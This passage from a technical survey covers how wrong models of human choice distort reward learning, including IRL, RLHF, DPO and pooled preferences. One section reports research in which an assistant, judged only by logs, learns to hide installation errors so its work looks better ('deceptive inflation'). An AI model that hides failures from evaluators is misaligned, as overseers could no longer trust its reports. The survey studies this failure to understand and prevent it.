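| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Omits some and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The large mean in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, with regret as high as 24.7. With only 24 cases per class, that mean has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is very uncertain.

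In extreme cases, the learner infers the opposite of the true reward. One simulated person had only two paths, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner wrongly assumed that the person's other options were all shorter paths with less lava. The chosen path was the worst of these assumed options, so the learner concluded that the person preferred long paths with more lava.

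The same thing can happen to the commuter. Suppose their rewards for the fast train, the bus, the slow train and walking are (2, 1, 0, −3). A strike stops the fast train and the bus, so they take the slow train. The learner, with β = 1, assigns equal prior probability to these rewards and their opposites, (−2, −1, 0, 3).

| Options the learner assumes | Probability it gives the true rewards |
|---|---|
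| Slow train, walking (correct) | 95% |
| Fast train, bus, slow train, walking | 66% |
| Fast train, bus, slow train | 12% |

Including walking corrects the inference because walking is the option the commuter actually rejected, but this doesn't always help enough. If walking were worth −1 instead of −3, the learner with all four options would assign only 27% probability to the true rewards.

Freedman and colleagues also tried a more natural bias in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The learner assumed the person had also considered a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. Wrongly including this one path led to a regret of 0.666.

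They proved, however, that some errors cancel out on average. If the person would choose the same option from the true set and the assumed set, and each pairing of the two is as likely as its reverse, the expected regret is zero, because swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain. Real errors are unlikely to be so balanced, since most IRL methods assume that the person could have demonstrated anything physically possible, which overstates the options.

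### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options. If the assumed set contains everything the person could have done, it also contains the options they rejected, so their choice can't look like the worst one available.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring toward assuming too few options. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, but can't keep the cup level. A learner that assumes they could have made any movement will infer that they wanted to spill some. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that if people always pick the best option they have, a learner that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. The best option in a set is also the best in any smaller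 set that contains it, so assuming too few options never rules out the true reward.

The two recommendations address different mistakes. A large set includes the poor options a person rejected, while a small set leaves out attractive options they never had. Freedman and colleagues' results are consistent with the case for a small set, since omitting options did no measurable harm on average when the learner didn't also add any. Together, the two analyses support including options the person clearly had, especially bad ones, and leaving out good ones they may not have had.

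Jonnavittula and Losey's proof and simulations showed that assuming too many options made learners overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that it tended to make them underconfident. When choices are noisy, an extra option can have either effect. In the example with options A, B and C, adding C moved the learner from 50% to 85%, but a learner that began 85% sure of hypothesis 1 would have dropped to about 49%.

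A learner can't count on building a small set by waiting for the person to demonstrate everything they can do, because people rarely demonstrate what they don't want. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that someone with β = 5 who can either tilt the cup or flip it over has at most a 29% chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their algorithm instead generates alternatives from each demonstration by adding small random deviations, using fewer joystick commands, or holding the commands steadier. The learner assumes that the person could have made these easier movements and chose something better.

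Ten students tested the method on three tasks with a robot arm. It estimated their rewards more accurately than either a learner that allowed every movement or one that considered only random deviations. But the experimenters had picked tasks that people couldn't perform as they wanted, which suits a method that assumes people meant to do better. If someone tilts a cup on purpose to pour a little out, the method might infer that they wanted to keep it level.

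### Options that depend on what people like

A learner that knows every choice set can still go wrong if it combines data from people whose options depend on their preferences. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, illustrate this with people choosing a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose one 75% of the time. The average chance of choosing a dog is therefore 62.5%. Adding a fish to the options doesn't change either group's chance of choosing a dog.

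Now suppose that three quarters of cat people are offered only a cat or a dog, while three quarters of dog people are offered a fish as well. Those offered two pets are then half cat people and half dog people, and 50% of them choose a dog. Those offered three pets are 90% dog people, and 70% of them choose a dog. A learner that can't tell cat people from dog people would infer that offering a fish makes dogs more appealing.

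More data can't correct this, because 50% and 70% are the true frequencies among the people who see each set. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that this kind of confounding can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if every individual follows the softmax formula. The bias can't arise if people's options are unrelated to who they are, or if everyone has the same preferences. It can therefore affect a learner that fits a single reward function to many people's demonstrations, but not one that studies a single person with stable preferences.

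Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of the problem in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Researchers had reconstructed each respondent's options from facts about them, listing driving, for instance, only for people with a license and a car in the household. At first, the options seemed to affect each other's appeal in both surveys, but the effect was no longer significant after accounting for respondents' characteristics (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping).

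One remedy is to weight each choice by the inverse of the probability that a person with the same recorded characteristics would face that set of options. Among those who see two pets, a cat person's choice gets a weight of 1/0.75 and a dog person's gets 1/0.25. This restores the population's ratio of one cat person to three dog people, and dogs make up 62.5% of the weighted choices. The method requires that the recorded characteristics explain how people came to have their options, and that everyone had some chance of facing every set. Another remedy is to let the reward depend on personal characteristics, which works if those characteristics fully account for differences in preferences.

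When Tomlinson and colleagues applied the weights to hotel bookings on Expedia, the apparent dislike of high prices shrank considerably. Their explanation is that the site already shows people hotels that suit them, so people can just take the cheapest. The researchers had no data on what people would choose from random lists, so they couldn't check the corrected estimates directly.

### Finding out what the person considered

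Without further assumptions, a learner can't tell from someone's choices alone which options they considered. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that one can always claim a person ignored everything except what they chose. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes two ways to address this problem: restricting how choice sets can form, or collecting richer data.

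The most direct way to get richer data is to show the person the options. In the example with A, B and C, a learner unsure whether C was available could offer all three and ask again. The person would pick C 84% of the time under hypothesis 1 and 9% of the time under hypothesis 2, so the answer would be very informative. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could check its assumed set of options with the person when a choice looks unrealistic.

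People can look at two options and still miss an important difference between them. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the log odds of preferring one option to another as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the gap in reward that the person would perceive after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay to it, and η is any habitual leaning, such as a tendency to pick whatever comes first. An even split between two options could mean they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. Xing proves that no number of such choices can separate the three quantities without further assumptions.

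Response times may help. Xing analyzed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave information about the size of the difference, which a single choice hardly reveals. But each response time gave little information. The judgments also had correct answers, so the result may not extend to preferences. Eye-tracking has a similar limitation, because people may look longer at an option they are already leaning toward.

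Economists have also developed methods that rely on assumptions about attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else they consider. Suppose a commuter normally takes the fast train but switches to the slow one when the bus is canceled. Under this assumption, the commuter must have considered the bus and preferred the fast train to it. The method is uninformative when the choice stays the same, and it assumes that choices contain no noise.

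*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) estimates how often people consider the alternatives by comparing their responses to different price changes. If people compare every insurance plan, a $100 increase in the price of their own plan should affect switching as much as a $100 cut in the price of every rival. If they look around only when their own plan gets worse, they will respond more to the increase. In a laboratory test where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods, the method accurately recovered how often each good had been available, using only the participants' choices. The method needs enough variation in prices and assumes a particular process by which people come to consider options.

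*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) takes a more cautious approach. It assumes only that each person considers at least some minimum number of options, and it lets the options they consider depend on their preferences in any way. For example, if a commuter considers at least two of the fast train, the bus and the slow train, and always picks the best one they consider, then taking the slow train shows that they prefer it to at least one of the others. It doesn't show which one, so a learner using this approach would be left with a range of possible rewards.

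## Wrong models of how people compare two outcomes

Instead of watching what someone does, a learner can show them two outcomes and ask which they prefer. The person doesn't need to be able to perform the task, and the learner knows which options they had. But it still has to assume how people's wants lead to their answers. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

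P(A ≻ B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P(A ≻ B) is the probability that the person prefers A to B, and G is the sum of the rewards in an outcome. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options.

Companies use this model to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a reward function to their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that score highly on it.

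The Bradley–Terry model makes three assumptions that can each be wrong: that people judge an outcome by its summed reward, that the noise in their answers depends only on the difference between the two sums, and that everyone has the same reward function.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

In tasks with many steps, people usually compare short segments of behavior. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge a segment only by the rewards within it. In their example, an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, but most people would presumably prefer the segment that approaches the goal.

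Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how much its actions cost compared with acting optimally:

regret = Σ (V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a))

Here V⋆(s) is the value of the best action in state s, and the sum runs over the steps of the segment. Each step away from the goal has a regret of 2, because it wastes one step and adds another for the way back, so two of them have a regret of 4. Steps toward the goal have a regret of 0. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people prefer the segment that moves toward the goal 98% of the time.

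The two models also disagree when luck affects the outcome. Suppose someone compares a punctual express from North, with a reward of 2.5, and a late one, with a reward of 0. They prefer the punctual train 92% of the time if they judge by summed reward, but are indifferent if they judge by regret, because the commuter made the same decision on both days.

To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. The van gains 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually loses a small amount for each move. Fifty participants gave 1,812 usable answers about pairs of segments. The regret model predicted these answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them well. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for random guessing, which correspond to typical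 probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person gave.

The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the learner had about 20 to 90 answers. With 180 or more, both models always did. Since nothing in the game was random, these results can't show whether people judge a segment by the quality of its decisions or by how much it improved the van's prospects.

Knox and colleagues also proved that with unlimited comparisons, judgments by regret determine the optimal policies, while judgments by summed reward may not. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of the same length, but the agent would now gain 1 per step and avoid the goal forever. Comparisons without noise can also leave out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a gamble has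 even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who judges by outcomes prefers winning to not playing, and not playing to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from their answers whether the gamble is worth taking.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

A learner that wrongly assumes people compare outcomes by summed reward may still do well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that when people judge by regret, the learner infers the advantage function, Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), which is zero for the best actions in each state and negative for all others.

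Using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm in the original environment. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V⋆ and then averaging over next states, and both changes preserve the policy order.

The advantage is less useful when the environment changes. At North, the express and the local both have an advantage of 0. If the express started running late every day, its true value would fall from 2 to 0, but the old advantage function would still assign 0 to both trains.

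Estimation errors can do harm even in the original environment. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the learned function, so the best action in a state may get a value above or below zero. An agent that can repeat a loop with a positive total will never finish the task, and if every loop has a negative total, it will finish even when it should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that maximized the long-run total with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which did better in 73 of them. Including steps with zero reward after the end of the task reduced the problem but did not remove it.

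Developers typically train a chatbot to maximize the score of its next response, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This analysis also offers a justification for that practice, which is hard to defend if the scores are rewards but correct if people judge each response as a decision, because the scores are then advantages. However, the evidence that people judge by regret comes from a driving game, so it is unclear whether they judge chatbots the same way.

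### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

A developer can try to change how people answer rather than change the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this with the same kind of driving game.

They first displayed each segment's summed reward or regret while people compared the segments. This made the answers fit the corresponding model significantly better (p < 0.01), but the method requires knowing the reward in advance. Next, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten participants in each group. This also worked (p < 0.01). But when the participants moved on to a different game, only the training in summed reward still had an effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

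Finally, they changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly toward judging by summed reward (p < 0.05). Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved people toward judging by regret instead.

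Answers that fit the model better don't always lead to a better reward function. People trained to compare summed rewards followed that model more closely than the control group, but the learner did worse with their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the reward functions that summed-reward comparisons can't distinguish. They suggest that developers could collect judgments of both outcomes and decisions. For a lottery, the first would show that winning is better than losing, and the second that the ticket wasn't worth buying.

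### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People may also misjudge an outcome because they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an evaluator sees some observations, forms beliefs about what happened, and compares outcomes by their expected return under those beliefs. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will infer how good each outcome looks instead of how good it is.

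One example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, a failure with visible errors −2, and a failure with hidden errors −3, because it is harder to fix. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Hidden failures and skipped installations both leave the log empty, and when the evaluator sees an empty log, they think the probability of a hidden failure is only 10%.

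| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.3 |

The assistant therefore learns to hide errors. Showing them would look better only if the evaluator gave hidden failures a probability above two thirds. Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant's policy looks better than the best policy and the evaluator overestimates it by more.

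The opposite failure is overjustification, where the assistant gives up some true value so that the evaluator underestimates its behavior less. Suppose an installation always works and is worth 4, but shows no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, and reading the log reduces that value by 1. If the evaluator believes that installations with no message succeed only half the time, a silent installation looks worth 2 and a logged one looks worth 3, so the assistant will learn to produce the unnecessary log.

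Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that looks best but isn't has more average overestimation, less average underestimation, or both, than any truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The gap between a policy's apparent and true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This gap is larger for the policy that only looks best, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower.

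A learner that knows exactly what the evaluator believes can correct for some of this, but not always all of it. The evaluator's answers don't change if one adds to the returns any amounts that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs after every possible observation. Lang and colleagues proved that the learner can determine the returns except for an overall constant and any such additions that some reward function can produce.

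In the installation example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, adding 1,000 to the reward for one and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the other leaves every answer unchanged. The changes cancel, as they do with the two platforms at South. So a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator could still reward the assistant for hiding errors.

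In four small simulations, standard training never found the best policy. A learner with the right model of the evaluator found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

More reassuringly, they also prove that if there is no such ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred returns. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's results about wrong dynamics, because the theorem assumes that no terms cancel. But the constant in the bound may be very large if some changes to the returns almost cancel out.

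### Noise that doesn't follow the formula

Even with fully informed evaluators, the Bradley–Terry model imposes a strict relation between answers to different questions. If people prefer the fast train to the bus with odds of 2.7 to 1, and the bus to the slow train with the same odds, the model implies that they prefer the fast train to the slow one with odds of 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a reward function can explain the answers exactly only if the odds multiply in this way.

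When people's choices don't follow the assumed model, a learner with enough data settles on the rewards whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the real answers, averaged over the pairs in the data, so the result depends on which pairs people saw. Suppose people choose the better option 73% of the time in every pair, perhaps because their mistakes come from inattention rather than close calls.

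| Pairs that people compare | Inferred gap between the fast and slow trains |
|---|---|
| Fast and slow trains only | 1.0 |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.4 |
| Fast train with bus, and bus with slow train | 2.0 |

Whether the fast train seems worth a supplement of 1.5 depends here on the developer's choice of questions.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the model fits exactly if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources. A developer can arrange this by generating good responses with one system and bad ones with another. The inferred reward is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is than the bad one to produce a given response. But the perfect fit reflects how the developer made the pairs rather than what people want.

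The formula also fails when labels are corrupted. Suppose 10% of answers are reversed at random. A learner that ignores the corruption then infers a gap of 0.78 when the true gap is 1, and 2.05 when it is 4. However large the true gap, the inferred one can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. The learner still orders each pair correctly, but it can get trade-offs wrong. Suppose one way of responding is better than another by 1 in three quarters of cases and worse by 4 in the rest. It is worse by 0.25 on average, but the learner estimates that it is better by 0.07.

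Some recent methods relax the formula by learning the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) alternates between fitting the scores and fitting an increasing curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) also allows an unknown curve when training language models. With this flexibility, the data may not determine how far apart the rewards are. In the example of the inattentive commuters, a curve that jumps to 73% for any positive difference fits the answers perfectly whatever the spacing of the three rewards, so the learner can no longer determine whether the supplement is worth paying.

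These methods also assume that a single score for each option can explain people's answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives guarantees that hold even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, with an extra term for how badly the model fits. But no set of scores can represent preferences that go in a circle, as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Training a language model directly on comparisons

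Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, it defines the reward of a response y to a prompt x in terms of the language model itself:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the same model before training, and Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt x. In this formula, β controls how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref, not how rational people are. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts π to fit people's choices between responses.

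Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO is also misspecified when the true reward doesn't correspond to any policy the language model can represent. DPO can then reverse preferences, make the policy worse, and become very sensitive to which pairs are compared.

Suppose training can only make a model's responses longer or shorter overall, and people value a long response at 1, a medium one at 2 and a short one at 0. If most of the data compare long with medium responses, people usually pick the medium one, so DPO trains the model to favor shorter responses. The model then produces more short responses, which people like least. A developer who first fitted an unrestricted reward function would find all three values. Starting from an even mix of the three lengths, training on that reward would correctly make responses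 longer. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding variables to DPO to bring its result closer to that of this two-stage method.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents another method, which remains consistent if either the model of people's preferences or the reference policy is correct. This could be valuable when the responses came from a known language model, since the developer then knows the reference policy much better than they know how people choose.

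*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a related risk for language models that predict the results of actions. Training such a model on comparisons between possible outcomes can make its initially accurate probabilities less accurate, even when the people who give the feedback are not at fault.

### People who want different things

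Developers usually pool answers from many people and fit a single reward function to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the answers depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects them but isn't an input to the reward function, such as who gave the answer.

In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find this information slightly annoying, so mentioning the grant has a utility of −1 for them and 10 for the other 20%. Mentioning it is then better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average. But if everyone picks the response they prefer, 80% choose the one that leaves out the grant, and the learner infers that mentioning it is worse by ln(0.8/0.2), or about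 1.4. The ranking is still wrong if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Users then choose the response that mentions the grant in 42% of comparisons, and the learner infers that mentioning it is worse by 0.34.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if all pairs appear equally often, the learned reward ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating another option, and voting theorists have studied it as an election rule. The best-fitting rewards must predict each option's total number of wins correctly, and an option's predicted total rises with its reward, so the option with more wins gets the higher reward.

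With more than two options, Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of commuters rank the fast train first, the bus second and the slow train last, while 40% rank the bus first, the slow train second and the fast train last. The fast train wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others. The bus wins 40% against the fast train and 100% against the slow train, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure that RLHF inherits from Borda count. Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, because the fast train would come first if the 60% pretended to prefer the slow train to the bus.

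Borda count ranks options by their average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons when people always pick what they prefer. For example, people would give the same answers about the Pell Grant if the information were worth only 1 to low-income students, but mentioning it would then be worse on average.

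Noisy answers contain some information about how much people care, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that this isn't enough. They assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1. They then divide the highest possible average utility by what a method achieves in the worst case. If each person gives only one answer, this ratio is at least

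(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every method, even with unlimited people. At β = 10, some population therefore gets only about a fifth of the possible utility. As β approaches zero, the bound falls to 1, which means no loss, because very noisy people reveal more about the strength of their preferences.

For large β, standard RLHF and DPO can do at least about twice as badly as this lower bound. Developers normally also keep the trained model close to the original one, and the worst case for these methods then grows exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback stays near the lower bound in both settings. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted policy, rather than fitting a reward function. These results are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't measure how much utility real users lose.

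To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a method that gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the learner which was which. They then checked how often each reward function preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

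| Reward function | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when each response was scored by its lowest plausible values, which penalizes responses that one group of answers favors and the other opposes. This caution is useful for safety, but it could suppress useful information that a majority finds mildly annoying, such as advice about the Pell Grant.

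### Which results about demonstrations still apply

Skalse and Abate intended their framework to apply to kinds of reward learning other than IRL. Their argument about near-indifference applies directly to comparisons, since someone who barely cares which outcome occurs splits their answers almost evenly. A wrong but constant β still only rescales the reward.

Wrong transition dynamics matter less if people do judge by summed reward. Lang and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry comparisons between whole trajectories then determine the return of every possible trajectory, up to a single constant. If the commuter gained 1,000 at platform 1 and lost 1,000 at platform 2, their comparison of the two arrivals would reveal this even if the learner didn't know how often each one happens.

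People who judge by regret would not reveal this difference, because both arrivals follow from the same decision. Their answers depend only on the advantage function, which is also all that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices reveal. The theorems about slightly wrong dynamics and discount factors therefore apply fully to these answers. The regret model fits people's answers better, but it brings back the ambiguity that comparisons of outcomes would have removed.

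A wrong discount factor γ can cause errors in the inferred reward even if people compare outcomes by summed reward. Potential shaping doesn't affect comparisons between complete trajectories that start in the same state, so a learner may infer a reward with large shaping terms that cancel under one γ but not under another. Comparisons between single steps would reveal these terms, but only if people ignored everything outside the step.

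The guarantee from Hong and colleagues is easier to obtain with comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and people judge by summed reward, the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability is concave in the weights. The inferred weights are then close to the true ones whenever the model is nearly right, the weights have limited ranges, and the pairs differ in enough ways to reveal each weight. The regret model lacks this concavity because V⋆ and Q⋆ depend on the best plan, which can change abruptly with the weights.

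## Learning the model of the demonstrator from data

Behavior alone can't determine both a demonstrator's reward and the model of how they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and also argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. This is an obstacle for researchers who might want the learner to infer the behavioral model together with the reward, because any model they write down may be partly wrong.

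### Many explanations of the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann divide behavior into a reward function R and a planner p, their term for a behavioral model, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner observes only the policy, p(R). They assume that the learner already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so it can't learn anything from more observation.

Suppose the slow train leaves South first, and the commuter takes it every day. They value the fast train 2 more than the slow one, but they are impatient and wait for a later train only if it is worth at least 3 more. Each row of the table predicts exactly what the commuter does.

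| Planner | Rewards (fast, slow) | Train an assistant would choose for them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first train unless the other is worth at least 3 more (the truth) | (2, 0) | Fast |
| Fully rational | (0, 1) | Slow |
| Fully anti-rational, always picks the worst option | (0, −1) | Fast |
| Takes the first train whatever the rewards are | (0, 0) | Either |
| Takes the first train unless the other is worth at least 3 less | (−2, 0) | Slow |

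The anti-rational explanation leads to the right train only because this commuter happens to be choosing the wrong one. The last row reverses the sign of the true reward and also reverses the planner's response to it, which leaves the behavior unchanged. This works for any planner and any reward.

Watching the commuter on days when the fast train leaves first doesn't help, because a fully rational commuter who enjoys boarding whichever train leaves first would also take the fast train on those days. In general, a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, and 0 for everything else, makes any behavior look rational. Observing the person in more environments does help if the learner knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward inferred under sufficiently different transition dynamics will transfer to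 new dynamics, even if the learner can't identify it completely.

When the planner is unknown, every reward function fits the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy. An assistant can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, always choosing the wrong train can lead to a regret of 2 per day, and choosing by coin toss can still lead to an average regret of 1.

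### Whether simplicity identifies the right explanation

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair.

A program that outputs a planner-reward pair fitting the behavior can be extended to output the behavior by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines can convert the behavior into a degenerate pair, such as a rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the person does. If these steps add at most c bits, the degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair. By the same reasoning, the true pair and its exact opposite differ in complexity by at most c bits.

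The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which a single symbol stands for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that can express the steps briefly, which seems fair because the steps are basic operations such as finding a maximum or changing a sign. They also show that counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't remove it either, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial.

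However, these results don't show that simplicity favors the wrong pair. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. If c were 20 and the true pair were the simplest, the prior could still make it about a million times more probable than a degenerate one. The argument therefore also needs the true pair to be much more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

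One reason they give is that a full account of human biases has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that judgments about which choices are irrational vary between cultures and individuals, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument. A third is that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple method for separating people's preferences from their mistakes.

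These reasons are much weaker than the theorems. The degenerate pairs also have to reproduce what people pay for chocolate and wine, so they contain most of the same detail as the true pair. The true pair is more complex only if it takes many extra bits to specify which parts of the behavior are mistakes. If the brain has fairly separate mechanisms for wanting and planning, the shortest description of a person's behavior might reflect that division. Otherwise, the division depends partly on the judgment of whoever describes the person, and the shortest description can't be expected to reveal it.

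One could raise the same objection to physics, since a "law" that lists every event needs only a few more bits than the shortest theory that predicts them. Physicists can often ignore such alternatives because they make the same predictions, but an assistant can't, because explanations that predict the same behavior may imply different ways to help.

The problem of the exact opposite remains even if the conjecture is false. If reversing both signs adds three bits, simplicity favors the true pair by only 8 to 1, and no observation of behavior can change those odds. A weak assumption about people is enough to exclude this alternative, such as that they usually do better than chance at getting what they want. A few more assumptions would exclude the other degenerate pairs in the table, but they would not exclude mixtures that use one degenerate explanation in some situations and another elsewhere.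 Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and infer that people must share some of them because people often agree about what others want.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help to infer what they want. In one example, Alice stays in a poker game with a strong hand while her opponent Bob bets confidently. She may want the money and have calculated that her cards will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her choice is the same in both cases, but inspecting her reasoning would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behavior. To do this with a human brain, researchers would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

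### Learning a planner across many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how well a learner can infer rewards with a few assumptions about the demonstrator. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption alone doesn't rule out the exact opposite of the true reward, so each of their two methods adds another.

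The first method assumes access to the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. It fits a planner to the demonstrator's behavior in those tasks, then searches for rewards that would make this planner produce the behavior seen in the other tasks. (Reddy and colleagues used known goals in a similar way to learn people's beliefs about the dynamics.) The second method assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains a planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrator's behavior.

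In both methods the planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculations that produce Q⋆. Its weights are adjustable, so it can learn to plan in a biased way. It is also differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a small change in the reward would change the policy, and use this to infer a reward from a policy.

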